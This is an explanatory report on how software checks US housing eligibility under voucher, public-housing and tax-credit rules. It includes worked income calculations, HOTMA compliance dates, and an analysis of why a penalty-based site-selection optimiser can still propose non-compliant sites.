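# Automated decisions under housing eligibility rules: how systems misapply the rules, and what human review must catch

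## Which housing decisions follow legal rules, and what software takes part in them?

Public bodies in the United States help people on low incomes with housing mainly by paying part of their rent or by subsidising developers who build homes and let them at limited rents. Both kinds of help come with detailed legal conditions. Software now does part of the work of checking families' incomes and immigration status, landlords' asking rents and developers' applications against those conditions.

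Federal rental aid falls far short of the need. Housing is usually considered affordable in the United States if it costs a household no more than 30% of its income, and about half of the country's renters pay more than that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Rental Assistance and Affordability* (2026). About 5.1 million households get federal help with the rent, according to *Federal Rental Assistance* from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a research institute in Washington. The Congressional Research Service estimates that this aid reaches one in four eligible households. It divided the 4.8 million renters with aid in 2023 by the 19.14 million renters with very low incomes, which generally means below half of the area median income (the midpoint of local incomes). The estimate is rough because some of those 19 million would fail other eligibility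 tests and some programmes admit people with higher incomes. Because places are scarce, an eligibility decision affects who gets one as well as who qualifies.

### The programmes and who decides in them

The largest programme is the Housing Choice Voucher, a subsidy that helps eligible households rent from private landlords. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) funds it, with $38.4 billion in 2026. About 2,100 housing authorities, the local or state public bodies that run vouchers and public housing under HUD's rules, decide who qualifies. The household finds a home and generally pays 30% of its income towards the rent, and the authority pays the landlord the rest each month, within limits. HUD's *Tenant-Based Rental Assistance*, part of its 2027 budget request, reports that vouchers serve about 2.4 million families, with an average income of roughly $18,800 a year and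 an average payment of $485 a month. (CBPP puts the number at 2.3 million families, or more than 5 million people.) The same request would bar authorities from issuing most new vouchers in 2027. It would also add work requirements and time limits for people who are neither elderly nor disabled, which would give authorities more tests to apply.

In public housing, the housing authority is generally also the landlord. HUD pays for operation and repairs ($8.3 billion in 2026), and about 2,700 authorities admit tenants and set their rents. HUD's *Public Housing Fund* reports about 860,000 units, occupied by about 775,000 households. These households are about as poor as voucher holders and pay an average of $433 a month towards rent and utilities.

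Project-based rental assistance attaches the subsidy to a privately owned building. The owner signs a contract with HUD, and tenants who move out cannot take the subsidy with them, according to HUD's *Project-Based Rental Assistance* for the 2026 budget year. Owners take applications and check incomes. HUD pays the owners and hires contract administrators to review how they run the buildings, process the monthly payments and answer residents' complaints. About 17,500 contracts cover some 1.2 million units, according to HUD's *Project-Based Rental Assistance* for 2027, and Congress provided $18.5 billion for 2026. Housing authorities can also attach some of their vouchers to particular units, as Oberdorfer (2026) described in written testimony to Congress. These "project-based vouchers" are part of the voucher programme, not of project-based rental assistance.

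The Low-Income Housing Tax Credit (the housing tax credit) pays for buildings. It cost the federal government an average of $14.4 billion a year in uncollected taxes before a 2025 law enlarged the programme. The Treasury allots credits to each state by population. Each state's allocating agency awards them to developers, who usually sell them to investors, mostly banks, for cash. *An Introduction to the Low-Income Housing Tax Credit* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) gives the example of a new apartment block with $1 million in qualifying costs, which earns credits of 9% of that amount, or $90,000, a year for ten years. Because the investors' cash replaces borrowing, the owner can charge lower rents.

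Tax-credit eligibility can refer to two different decisions. The first is which projects receive credits, which the allocating agency decides under its allocation plan (officially the Qualified Allocation Plan), a public document that sets the thresholds and priorities. Federal law requires every plan to favour projects that serve the poorest households and that stay affordable longest, and states add their own criteria. Developers compete for the 9% credits. California's allocating agency, CTCAC, wrote in its 2025 report that it had to turn away more than half of the applications for lack of credits. A smaller 4% credit is available without that competition if tax-exempt bonds finance enough of the project, at least 25% since the start of 2026.

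The other decision is which households may live in the finished units. The owner checks whether households qualify, and the allocating agency monitors the owner. Under one common option, at least 40% of the units must go to households with incomes at or below 60% of the area median. O'Neill stresses in *Low-Income Housing Tax Credits* that the rent cap is based on this income limit, not on what the tenant earns. Suppose the median for a family is $80,000. The income limit is then $48,000, and the highest rent is 30% of that, or $1,200 a month. A family with an income of $24,000 qualifies but may still have to spend 60% of its income on rent. A voucher would generally reduce its share to $600 a month. Many families therefore use both. O'Neill reports that in 2019, 69% of the poorest households in tax-credit housing also had a voucher or other rental aid. As a result, two organizations may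 check the same family's income under two sets of rules.

Developers completed 3.7 million tax-credit units between 1987 and 2023. HUD's *Tenants in LIHTC Units as of December 31, 2023* lists 3.08 million as active. About an eighth of those are in California, which sent HUD no tenant data for 2023 because it was moving to a new compliance reporting system.

### One voucher application, from waiting list to recertification

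When a parent with two children applies to the local housing authority for a voucher, the application goes on a waiting list. Software typically orders the list by date and by any preferences the authority has adopted. Who comes off the list also depends on a federal target, which requires three quarters of the households that newly receive vouchers to have extremely low incomes, meaning below 30% of the area median or the federal poverty line, whichever is higher (Gramlich and Calabro, *Housing Choice Vouchers*, 2026).

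When a family reaches the top of the waiting list, the housing authority verifies its eligibility. HUD's *Eligibility Determination and Denial of Assistance* (2022), a guidebook for public housing, sets out three tests that also apply to vouchers: the applicants must count as a family, their income must fall under the limit, and they must have citizenship or an eligible immigration status. Staff collect payslips and identity documents and query federal databases. Enterprise Income Verification (EIV), a HUD system that compares tenants' records with federal data, shows whether any member of the household already receives aid elsewhere and whether an adult owes money to another authority. Authorities check immigration status through SAVE, an online service of US Citizenship and Immigration Services that now covers citizenship too.

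The family then looks for an apartment. A private landlord may run its own checks with tenant-screening software, and some of these products use algorithms or artificial intelligence, according to Congress's audit office, GAO. Fair housing law applies to the landlord's choice of tenant, which is separate from the authority's decision on eligibility. GAO notes that federal agencies have issued guidance on how that law applies to AI screening. Once a landlord agrees, the authority inspects the unit and must determine that the rent is reasonable. Vendors also sell software for this step. AffordableHousing.com, a listings company, released a rent-approval tool in April 2026. BriefGlance's *New Tech Aims to Unclog Affordable Housing Voucher Bottleneck* (2026) describes the tool in promotional terms.

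The authority's software then calculates the rent. It takes the verified income, applies the deductions and produces two amounts, the family's share and the authority's payment. HUD recently deployed its own system, the Enterprise Voucher Management System, which helps calculate how much money each authority needs. HUD intends the system to work from household records and to pick up a rent change or a move within two or three days. A wrong figure in one family's record could then affect the authority's funding as well as the family's rent.

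A year later the family has to show that it still qualifies. In San Diego County, tenants do this through a vendor's online portal (San Diego County, *How a Resident Completes Recertification in RentCafe*, 2026). In June 2025 the board of Pittsburgh's housing authority approved a contract of about $160,000 with the company Bob.ai for a one-year pilot. An AI system would scan applications and supporting documents and write a report for a housing specialist, who would decide. The authority planned the pilot because of its workload. It had more than 5,100 vouchers in use and about a dozen specialists, plus five new ones, and the director of its voucher programme told Route Fifty that "it's easy to miss a date or a signature" (*Pittsburgh to launch AI pilot to expedite affordable housing applications*, 2025). EIV is used again at recertification, but federal agencies share its income data only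 quarterly, so a tenant who lost a job last month can still appear as employed.

If a housing authority decides that a family owes more rent or no longer qualifies, the family can contest the decision. HUD's *HCV Connect* (2026), a newsletter for housing authorities, lists new guides for tenants, including one on how to request a formal hearing.

### What each kind of system produces, and how it errs

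The term "AI" is too broad to distinguish the programs used along this route. Sorting them by output is more useful, because the output largely determines what a mistake looks like and who could notice it.

A rule engine is software in which people have written the legal rules as explicit conditions and calculations. It produces a definite result, such as "over the income limit" or a rent of $412. The result can be wrong because the programmers misread the rule, left out an exception or missed an amendment, or because someone entered a wrong figure. A programming mistake recurs in every case of the same type, but it is fairly easy to reproduce and repair. HUD's public housing portal is probably a rule engine. HUD says the portal automatically approves about two thirds of housing authorities' operating subsidy forms.

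A database match compares two sets of records and reports where they agree or differ. EIV and SAVE are the main examples in housing. The result is a flag, which signals that a record may break a rule but is not a finding of ineligibility. The records may be out of date, belong to someone else with a similar name, or be accurate but irrelevant, as when EIV shows income that the rules exclude.

A predictive score estimates how likely something is from patterns in past cases. HUD hopes that a new data warehouse will allow "predictive identification of troubled or near troubled" housing authorities and properties. Such a score can be well calibrated across many cases and still be wrong about a particular case. No eligibility rule depends on one, so an estimated 90% chance that a household has unreported income does not itself show that the household broke a rule.

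A learned optimiser is a program that has learned, usually through many rounds of trial and error, to choose options that raise a numerical score. In housing, it might propose a set of building sites. The designers have to translate the legal rules into rewards and penalties that make up the score, and much of the risk comes from this step. If the penalty for breaking a threshold is too small, a plan can score very well even though it includes sites that the allocating agency would have to reject.

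A language model produces text, such as an answer to a question about the rules, a summary of a file or a figure copied from a payslip. The text may misstate a rule, overlook an exception or give a figure that isn't in the documents, and it will read just as smoothly as a correct answer. A written report like the one Pittsburgh planned carries this risk if a language model drafts it.

Commercial products often combine several of these types of software. A language model may misread the income on a payslip and pass the wrong figure to a rule engine, which then calculates the wrong rent even though its own code is correct.

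### Limits, calculations, judgments and procedures

The rules vary by program, and the simplest are numerical limits. For example, a family can enter public housing only if its income is no more than the local limit, generally 80% of the area median. A computer can check this if it has the family's correct income and the correct table of limits.

Calculations use several inputs and follow a prescribed order of steps. Federal rules prorate the aid when only some members of a family have an eligible status, so a family of four with three eligible members gets about three quarters of the full subsidy. The definition of income is longer than the proration rule and has many exceptions, but applying it is mostly arithmetic once someone has classified each payment.

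Other rules are standards that need judgment. An authority must decide whether a rent is "reasonable" or whether housing is "adequate". Some definitions that look mechanical also need judgment. In HUD's guidebook, a child who is "temporarily away from the home" in foster care still counts as a member of the family, and a disability must be one "of long-continued and indefinite duration". Software can apply a cut-off for how many months count as temporary, but whoever chose the cut-off has made that judgment for every family.

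Procedural duties govern how the authority acts, whether or not its eligibility decision is correct. It must notify an unsuccessful applicant of the denial, explain why it found the family ineligible, and give the applicant a chance to dispute the decision. It must also keep a record of what it verified. HUD requires files on income, disability status and citizenship, along with inspection reports and evidence that the rent was reasonable, in a form that auditors can check quickly. An authority that uses software to reach the correct result can therefore still break the law if it sends no notice or cannot show how it reached that result.

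### Wrongful flags and missed violations

A wrongful flag, or false positive, is a flag on a household or project that meets the rule. A missed violation, or false negative, is a case that breaks a rule but that the system passes. For a given system, reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. An income match that flags every difference of $50 or more will catch more violations than one that ignores differences under $2,000, but it will also flag many more people who have done nothing wrong.

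When violations are rare, most of the households that software flags may have broken no rule, even if the software is fairly accurate. Suppose a housing authority has 5,000 voucher households, about as many as Pittsburgh's, and 2% of them break a rule. If its software catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 5% of the households that comply, it will flag 90 households correctly and 245 wrongly, so nearly three in four flags will be mistakes. Whether these mistakes do any harm depends on what happens between the flag and the decision. Human review matters at this stage. It means examination by a person who has the evidence and the authority to change the result before it takes effect.

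A wrongful flag mostly harms the household, which has to find documents and take time off work, and may lose its aid. HUD asks for $35.6 billion to renew vouchers in 2027, or roughly $1,200 a month for each family in the programme. The average family's income is less than $1,600 a month, so few could replace that amount themselves. In a tax-credit competition, a wrongful decision harms the developer of a sound project and the tenants who would have lived there.

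A missed violation hurts taxpayers first, and also people still waiting for housing help. Housing authorities spent 105.6% of the voucher money appropriated for 2024, according to Oberdorfer, so a subsidy for an ineligible household leaves less for an eligible one. The eligible household will probably never learn of this, and has no decision to appeal even if it waits an extra year. By contrast, a family that loses a voucher by mistake knows at once that something has happened and can ask for a hearing. In tax-credit buildings, investors also carry part of the risk, because the Internal Revenue Service can take back credits if a project breaks the income or rent rules.

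## Why are the eligibility rules hard to turn into software?

The arithmetic in the rent rules is easy to program. Classifying each payment and person correctly is harder, and so is knowing which version of the rules applies on a given day.

An invented family of two parents and two children lives where the median income for a family of four is $80,000. The parents together earn $47,000 a year. Their daughter is 18, attends school full time and earns $6,000 a year from weekend work. Their son is 7, and his after-school care costs $5,200 a year. The family has $50,000 in a savings account paying $300 in interest, and an old camper van worth $4,000. They already hold a voucher, and the housing authority's annual review of their income takes effect on January 1, 2027. On that date, most authorities must start applying the income rules of the Housing Opportunity Through Modernization Act (HOTMA),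 a 2016 law, in full.

### The voucher calculation

The authority first works out the family's annual income. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Annual income* (2024) counts every amount that the rules do not specifically exclude. This includes adults' wages and minors' unearned income, such as a survivor's benefit, but not the earnings of children under 18. The daughter has turned 18, so her wages would count in full if she were not a full-time student. The earnings of full-time students other than the head of the household or the head's spouse count only up to the amount of the deduction for a dependent. That amount rises from $500 to $525 in 2027, according to IHCDA's *2027 Annual Inflationary Adjustments and Passbook Rate* (2026), a notice from Indiana's allocating agency. So $525 of the daughter's $6,000 counts.

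The $300 of interest also counts, because it is actual income. The camper van has no income that the authority can calculate. For such assets, the rules sometimes require the authority to impute income, which means assuming a return at a "passbook" savings rate set by HUD (0.38% in 2027). The authority does this only if the family's net assets exceed $54,898. This family's savings and van total $54,000, so the rules exclude both from net family assets and the authority imputes no income. The family's annual income is $47,000 + $525 + $300, or $47,825.

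The authority then deducts $525 for each of two dependents, since a full-time student remains a dependent after 18. It also deducts the $5,200 for after-school care. eCFR's *Definitions*, from the government's online edition of the regulations, limits this deduction to the care of children under 13. That leaves an adjusted income of $41,575.

The family's monthly payment is the greatest of four amounts:

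- 30% of monthly adjusted income, which is $1,039
- 10% of monthly income before deductions, which is $399
- any part of a welfare payment that a public agency designates for housing, which is nothing here
- the authority's minimum rent, which can be at most $50

The family therefore pays $1,039. Without the childcare deduction it would pay $130 more.

### The same family in a tax-credit apartment

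Suppose the family wants to move to a tax-credit apartment with an income limit of 60% of the median, or $48,000, in a state that uses the same 2027 figures. The owner compares that limit with the family's annual income before deductions. That income is $47,825, so the family qualifies by $175.

If the family were applying for its first voucher, it would probably not qualify, because new voucher holders normally need an income below half the median, which here is $40,000. Savings can also make a family eligible for one programme but not the other. From 2027 an authority must turn away voucher applicants with net assets above $109,797, but IHCDA notes that this limit does not apply to tax-credit housing. A family with modest wages and $120,000 in the bank could therefore rent the apartment but not get the voucher.

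After the family moves in, its income can rise above the $48,000 limit without consequence until it reaches 140% of that limit, or $67,200. Beyond that point the family can still stay, and its apartment keeps counting towards the owner's tax credits unless the owner lets the next vacant apartment of the same or smaller size in the building to a household over the income limit. Software that holds only the family's record can detect that the family's income has passed $67,200. To determine whether anyone has broken a rule, it also needs records of which apartments fell vacant afterwards and who moved into them.

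### One mistake at a time

The table shows what happens to the family if the software makes a single kind of mistake and gets everything else right.

| Mistake | Annual income | Adjusted income | Monthly payment | Tax-credit apartment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $47,825 | $41,575 | $1,039 | Qualifies |
| Deducts an older $480 per dependent | $47,825 | $41,665 | $1,042 | Qualifies |
| Leaves the daughter out of the household | $47,300 | $41,575 | $1,039 | Refused |
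| Imputes income on all $54,000 of assets | $48,030 | $41,780 | $1,045 | Refused |
| Counts all of the daughter's earnings | $53,300 | $47,050 | $1,176 | Refused |

The outdated deduction costs the family about $2 a month. The same figure also caps the student earnings that count as income, so a program that stores it once and uses the old value in both places overcharges this family by only about $1 a month. At an authority that has not yet switched to the new rules, the old figure of $480 is still correct for a review that takes effect on December 1, 2026.

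Leaving out the daughter has no effect on the voucher payment, because her countable earnings and her deduction are both $525 and cancel out. A tester who compared only the rents would miss the error. But HUD sets the income limit for three people at 90% of the limit for four, so the family would face a limit of $43,200 and lose the apartment.

The imputation mistake could begin with a program still using the 2026 threshold of $52,787, which the family's $54,000 in assets exceeds. If the program otherwise followed the current rules, it would impute income only on the camper van, adding $15. The larger error in the table, $205, comes from applying the rate to the savings as well, on top of the interest they actually paid. This puts the family $30 over the tax-credit limit. HUD's *Public Housing Agency Compliance Deadline for Sections 102 and 104* (2026) forbids counting both actual and imputed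 income for the same asset. In a similar example it gives, a family with $90,000 in savings, stocks and a recreational vehicle has only $20 of imputed income, all from the vehicle.

Counting all of the daughter's earnings causes the largest error, about $137 a month. It is also an easy mistake, because a program that records her date of birth but not her student status would treat her as an ordinary adult earner.

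An authority still complies with the voucher rules if its figure for a family's adjusted income is off by $30 a month or less, although it must repay a family that it overcharged. The deduction and imputation mistakes both fall within that margin. The tax-credit income limit has no such margin, so an error too small to break the voucher rules can still make the family lose the apartment.

Some mistakes favour the household. If the parents earned $6,000 more, their annual income would be $53,825. A program that reused the voucher's adjusted income in the tax-credit test would count only $47,575, and the household would appear to qualify. The owner would miss the violation and could lose tax credits.

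### A test that depends on the whole building

Owners of tax-credit buildings can choose an average income test instead of a single limit. The owner gives each low-income apartment its own limit, from 20% to 80% of the area median income in steps of ten percentage points, and the limits must average no more than 60%. At least 40% of the building's apartments must meet the test. The family in the example could rent an apartment designated at 60% or 70%, but not an identical one designated at 50%, where the limit is $40,000.

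A building with ten apartments, five designated at 40% and five at 80%, averages exactly 60%. If the owner misreads a payslip and lets one of the 40% apartments to a family that earns too much, that apartment no longer counts, and the other nine average about 62%. To get back to 60%, the owner also has to leave one of the 80% apartments out of the credit calculation, even though its tenants meet every condition.

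*Low-Income Housing Tax Credit Compliance* (2026), a guide from the accounting firm CLA, describes an earlier "cliff effect", in which one noncompliant apartment could endanger the whole project's qualification. Final regulations from the Internal Revenue Service now let the owner rely on a group of apartments that still meets the average. In exchange, CLA notes, owners have to track and document each apartment's designation more closely.

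The 140% rule changes in these buildings too. The threshold is 140% of the apartment's own limit or of the 60% limit, whichever is higher. A household in a 40% apartment can earn up to $67,200 before the duty to fill the next vacancy begins, and one in an 80% apartment can earn up to $89,600. A programmer who multiplied each apartment's own limit by 1.4 would set the threshold for the 40% apartment more than $22,000 too low.

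### Local choices and loose terms

Federal rules let each housing authority set some of its own policies, which it records in an administrative plan. HUD's *Implementation Guidance* (2023) marks, topic by topic, where authorities and owners have this choice. An authority may offer deductions beyond the federal ones. It may accept a family's own statement that its assets are below the threshold, provided it verifies the assets every three years. Under an option called "safe harbor", it may use the income figure that another benefit programme has already calculated, even if that programme treats the daughter's wages differently. Two authorities can therefore correctly calculate different rents for the same family. A vendor that sells one product to hundreds of authorities has to build a setting for each choice, and someone at each authority has to set it correctly.

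Some local policies also leave room for judgment. A family member who is permanently in a nursing home no longer belongs to the household, and that person's income does not count. Fresno Housing's *Income and Subsidy Determinations* (2026), a chapter of one authority's plan, relies on a medical professional to say whether the stay is permanent. If the professional cannot say, the authority "generally" treats the absence as temporary, and the family may present evidence that it is permanent. The decision affects household size, income and possibly deductions.

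Labels can also mislead. *Items Adjusted for Inflation Annually by HUD*, a chart from the Texas housing agency (TDHCA), lists $52,787 as the "Asset Limitation Threshold" for 2026, but that is the amount above which an authority imputes income. The asset limit that bars a family from admission was twice as high in 2026, at $105,574. An eligibility test that used the Texas figure as the asset limit would wrongly turn away families with $60,000 in savings.

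Even the period that "annual income" covers depends on why staff are calculating it. HACFM's *Income and Assets Fact Sheet* (2025), from a local housing authority, explains that staff estimate income for the coming 12 months when they admit a family or review its income partway through the year. At the annual review, they start with income from the previous 12 months and adjust for changes. If one of the parents changed jobs in October, the same payslips could give different totals under the two methods until staff adjusted the annual review figure for the new job.

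### HOTMA and its moving dates

HOTMA changed several of these calculations at once. Before HOTMA, if a family had more than $5,000 in assets, an authority had to count either the actual income from all the assets or an imputed income based on the passbook percentage of their value, whichever was greater, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *2023 CFR Rent Rules Pre HOTMA* (2023). HOTMA raised that threshold to $50,000, adjusted yearly for inflation. It also introduced the asset limit for admission, increased the deduction for elderly and disabled households, and made less of their medical costs deductible.

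Congress passed the Housing Opportunity Through Modernization Act in 2016, and HUD's final rule took effect on January 1, 2024. HUD at first gave housing authorities until January 1, 2025, to comply. But authorities report each household's details to HUD electronically, and the replacement for HUD's old reporting system was not ready. According to HUD's *Housing Opportunity Through Modernization Act (HOTMA) Sections 102 and 104* (2024), the law had raised the deduction for elderly and disabled households to $525 from January 2024, but authorities could not apply it because the old system could not accept the higher amount. This cost those tenants about $3 a month each.

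HUD responded by delaying part of the law. Authorities still had to adopt the new income exclusions and definitions, and the tolerance for small errors, by July 1, 2025. This is why Fresno Housing's chapter for 2026 applies the HOTMA version of the student exclusion even though it is labeled "Pre HOTMA" in its file name.

Owners of buildings with project-based rental assistance, which HUD runs through its multifamily office, have had separate deadlines. HUD's *Revised Compliance Date* (2024) moved their deadline from January to July 2025, and HUD's *Extension of Mandatory Compliance Date* (2025) moved it to January 2026. In December 2025, HUD delayed it by another year, according to NAHRO's *HUD Office of Housing Notice Extends HOTMA Compliance Date for Multifamily Housing* (2025). LeadingAge, an association that includes providers of housing for older people, explained that HUD still had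 to finish new forms and rent software. On November 2, 2026, HUD postponed the deadline a fourth time, to January 2028, according to Van Horn's *HUD Officially Delays HOTMA Compliance Date for Multifamily Housing Programs* (2026).

In early December 2026 the dates stand as follows.

| Programme | When HOTMA's income and asset rules become compulsory |
|---|---|
| Vouchers and public housing, most authorities | Partly since July 1, 2025; in full from January 1, 2027 |
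| Authorities in Moving to Work, or that use only HUD's free reporting software | Partly since July 1, 2025; HUD has yet to set a date for the rest |
| Project-based rental assistance and other HUD multifamily programmes | January 1, 2028 |
| HOME and the Housing Trust Fund, which finance affordable housing, and HOPWA, which houses people with HIV | January 1, 2027 |
| Housing tax credit | Each state's agency sets its own date |

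Moving to Work is a HUD programme that lets selected authorities depart from some standard rules. The date for HOME, the Housing Trust Fund and HOPWA comes from a December 2025 rule, which PolicyRisk's *HUD Pushes Housing Rules Deadline to 2027 for Smoother Prep* (2025) summarises. For tax credits, Indiana already applies the new thresholds, while Maryland kept interim guidance in place and tied it to HUD's date when that date was still January 2027 (Maryland DHCD's *Amended Housing Opportunity Through Modernization Act Interim Guidance for LIHTC Properties*). The latest postponement may therefore affect owners in Maryland as well. HUD's immigration-status rule is due to take effect on December 14, 2026, according to NHLP (2026), a housing law group.

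Whether the new rules apply depends on when a decision takes effect, not when staff work on it. Authorities often begin an annual review 120 days before it takes effect. Since September 2026, staff have had to use the new rules for reviews that take effect in January while finishing December's under the old ones. Their software needs both versions of the rules and a way to choose between them for each household.

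HUD's reporting system makes the change harder to check. HUD adapted the old form for authorities whose software cannot yet produce the new one. The form's automated checks still use the old values, so HUD turned seven error messages into warnings that don't block a submission. An authority that correctly enters the 2026 deduction of $500 per dependent gets a warning that the figure must be $480, which HUD says staff may ignore once they have confirmed the amount. Entering the outdated $480 triggers no such warning. Staff must also enter zero for imputed income and include any real amount in a different field. An auditor who relied on the zero would wrongly conclude that no family had imputed income.

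While housing authorities switch to the new rules, the correct payment for a household can depend on which medical deduction rule applies. Take a retired couple with an income of $20,000 and medical bills of $3,000. Under the old rules, they deduct the part of the bills above 3% of their income, plus $400 as an elderly household, and pay $430 a month. Under the new rules, they deduct only the part above 10%, plus $575 in 2027, and pay $461. If they qualify for phased relief, the threshold is 5% in the first year, so they pay $436, and 7.5% in the second, so they pay $448 if nothing else changes. But if the first thing the authority processes after the switch is a minor update to their record, the 3% threshold stays until the next full review.

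Suppose two such couples, neither eligible for relief, live in neighbouring apartments in a tax-credit building in January 2027. One has a voucher. The other's apartment is under a project-based contract, and the owner has not yet switched to HOTMA. The couples have the same income and medical bills, but the one with the voucher pays $461 and the other pays $430, and both amounts are correct. The owner certifies each couple for the tax credit under income rules that depend on the state's own timetable.

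## How well does a system choose building sites under tax-credit rules?

Before a family can apply for a tax-credit apartment, an allocating agency must decide to award the building credits. The agency applies fixed conditions, a points competition and a good deal of its own discretion. AURA, a research system from February 2026, automatically searches for building sites under these rules, and its developers report that 94.3% of the sites it proposes comply. That figure means less than it seems to, mainly because the sites were checked against a database of rules rather than the law itself.

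### How New York ranks applications

AURA's developers describe a trial in New York City, where the Department of Housing Preservation and Development (HPD) has awarded credits since 1988. HPD's *2026 Low Income Housing Tax Credit Qualified Allocation Plan* (2026) has two stages. An application must first meet 14 thresholds. For example, the applicant must control the site, show commitments for all the financing, and have a market study that demonstrates a need for the housing. HPD stops reviewing an application if it misses any threshold.

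Applications for the competitive 9% credits then receive a score out of 100, and HPD reserves credits in rank order until they run out. Projects seeking the 4% credit must also pass the thresholds.

| Group of criteria | Maximum points | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness | 18 | Environmental review complete, building plans approved |
| Cost-efficiency | 25 | Low total cost, few credits requested per apartment |
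| City policy | 17 | Location in a favoured area, apartments with social services |
| Project and applicant | 30 | Lower rents, small buildings, preservation of existing homes |
| Special priority | 10 | Whatever the Commissioner judges to be an important initiative |

A site's location earns an application at most nine points: one for a qualified census tract (a low-income area that HUD designates for the tax credit), five for an area with little affordable housing, and three for a neighbourhood where the city has planned public investment. Another five points depend on building on city land or buying a difficult site from the city. None of the 23 scored criteria concerns public transport. So a program that finds excellent parcels can directly improve only a small part of an application.

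A developer also can't work out the whole score in advance, because some of it depends on the other applications. A project earns four points if its costs are in the lower half for its type, and five if its investors pay at least two cents more per dollar of credit than the average across all applications. The minimum score also depends on the other applicants. HPD sets it 20% below the average score, so an average of 60 gives a minimum of 48. But the next sentence of the plan excludes projects "scoring under 20% of the average score", which, read literally, would make the minimum 12 in the same example. Someone who reads both sentences will probably settle on 48, but a programmer who encoded only the second would let nearly every project through.

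The Commissioner can also give a project seven special priority points, enough for a project with 58 points to overtake one with 64. The Commissioner may also award credits out of rank order if the award complies with federal law, furthers the city's housing goals and serves its residents, but the city must then publish a written explanation. For 2026, HPD's *Notice of Availability of Low Income Housing Tax Credits* (2026) set aside 40% of the credits for supportive housing, in which most apartments go to homeless tenants, so an ordinary project could lose to a supportive one with a lower score.

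The Massachusetts Executive Office of Housing and Livable Communities' *2025-2026 Qualified Allocation Plan* requires every application to fit at least one of five priority categories. One covers investment in distressed neighbourhoods and another covers family housing in places with good access to jobs and schools, so two very different sites can both meet this requirement.

### What GAO found about the agencies' discretion

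Federal law allows selection criteria to differ between tax-credit plans. Section 42 of the Internal Revenue Code lists ten subjects that every plan's criteria must cover, including project location and energy efficiency, and otherwise requires criteria "appropriate to local conditions".

GAO's *Low-Income Housing Tax Credit* (2016) examined how agencies used this freedom. GAO analysed 58 plans, most of them from 2013, and visited nine agencies. Of the 58 plans, 54 used points or thresholds, and 35 did not mention every criterion and preference the law requires. Five of those 35 plans came from agencies that GAO visited, and all five agencies could show that they still applied the missing requirements through other documents. Michigan kept several in a scoring attachment, and Nevada had one in its application package. A rule database built from the plans alone would have omitted these requirements.

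Local officials' discretion affected where housing could go. Twelve agencies required a letter of support from local officials before reviewing or approving a project, and ten others gave points for one. Virginia stopped giving those points after learning that officials were choosing projects by personal preference. In Texas, a developer was convicted of corruption in 2010 in a case involving a cheap apartment for a state representative who supported the developer's projects. HUD officials warned that such letters could have a discriminatory influence on where affordable housing gets built, and software that enforced the letter requirement perfectly would have reproduced the problem.

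GAO also looked at the "basis boost", which raises the costs used to calculate the credit by up to 30%. Agencies may give it to buildings outside the federally designated areas if the project needs it to be financially feasible. Arizona gave it to every project, on the grounds that nearly all of them needed it. Virginia had given it automatically to buildings with certain green certifications, including one whose developer had neither requested it nor shown a need for it. Virginia changed this practice after GAO's visit.

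The agencies' own association, NCSHA, took a more favourable view in *GAO Releases Report on State Housing Credit Program Administration*, emphasising that states ran the programme largely in line with federal law. GAO's evidence is compatible with that, but it also shows little checking by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which did not regularly review the plans. GAO's *Low-Income Housing Tax Credit* (2015) counted only seven IRS audits of the 56 state agencies since 1986.

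The counts describe allocation plans from 2013, so they are dated. According to GAO, the IRS has since carried out all three recommendations from 2016, but these concerned violations in finished buildings, not the content of allocation plans. GAO's larger proposal was that Congress make HUD a joint administrator of the tax credit. GAO notes that as of February 2026, Congress had not given HUD an oversight role.

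### How AURA searches for sites

AURA (Autonomous Urban Resource Allocator) is an optimiser trained by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. It has four cooperating components, which its developers call agents. One analyses the parcels and the connections between them, such as shared transit lines. Another estimates whether a site complies with the rules, a third proposes sites, and the fourth combines the results.

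The program has four objectives: good access to transport and services, low environmental impact, low construction cost and social equity. These can conflict, so the developers train 20 versions, each with different weights on the objectives. They then discard any solution that another one matches or beats on every objective. Planners can choose among the rest, for example by accepting a higher construction cost for better access.

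Part of the score comes from a separate network that forecasts effects on residents' health, education and income over ten years. The network uses records of 348 developments completed between 2010 and 2024. Only the older developments can have ten years of results, so there is little data for forecasting the later years.

The developers encoded 127 federal and local constraints. The compliance component, a small neural network, outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each constraint, which is a learned estimate of whether the parcel complies. The network might return 0.97 for a zoning constraint, whereas a rule engine would look up the parcel's zoning district and return yes or no.

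Training also includes a penalty for violations. For each constraint, the program calculates a quantity *c* that is zero or negative if the site complies and positive if it doesn't. The penalty is then:

penalty = 10 × the sum of max(0, *c*)² over all 127 constraints

A constraint that the site meets adds nothing. The factor of 10 is the penalty weight, and the developers chose it.

### Why a penalty leaves violations

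The formal goal of the training problem is compliance with probability 1, meaning the program should never propose a site that breaks a rule. This kind of penalty cannot guarantee that.

Because violations are squared, small ones add very little to the penalty. Suppose a site's only fault is that the planned building exceeds a size limit, and *c* is the excess as a fraction of the limit. A building 100% over the limit adds 10 to the penalty, while one 10% over adds only 0.1. Both buildings are ineligible, though, if the limit is a condition of eligibility.

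A building that breaks the size limit can even score higher than one that meets it. Suppose the rest of the score rises by 2 points for each 100% by which a building exceeds the limit, and the penalty is 10*v*², where *v* is the excess as a fraction of the limit. The total then changes by 2*v* − 10*v*², which is highest at *v* = 0.1, so the best-scoring building is 10% too big. With a penalty weight of 50 instead of 10, it would be 2% too big. A heavier weight shrinks the excess further, but no finite weight brings it to zero.

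Some rules can't be broken by a small amount. For example, a parcel is either in a permitted zone or not. A heavy enough penalty can outweigh the benefit of breaking such a rule, provided that the program detects the violation. Even then, training improves average results over thousands of trials, and a rare violation hardly changes the average.

With a hard constraint, the software removes every non-compliant site before choosing among the rest, so transit access or cheap land cannot compensate for a violation. This guarantees compliance with the rules as encoded. But if a rule is encoded incorrectly, the software can also exclude lawful sites, whatever their advantages.

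The developers tested several penalty weights on the New York data. The last column gives their overall measure, from 0 to 1, of the trade-offs AURA found among the four objectives.

| Penalty weight | Sites that comply | Objective measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.4% | 0.712 |
| 5 | 89.7% | 0.724 |
| 10 (chosen) | 94.3% | 0.729 |
| 20 | 96.2% | 0.726 |
| 50 | 97.8% | 0.721 |

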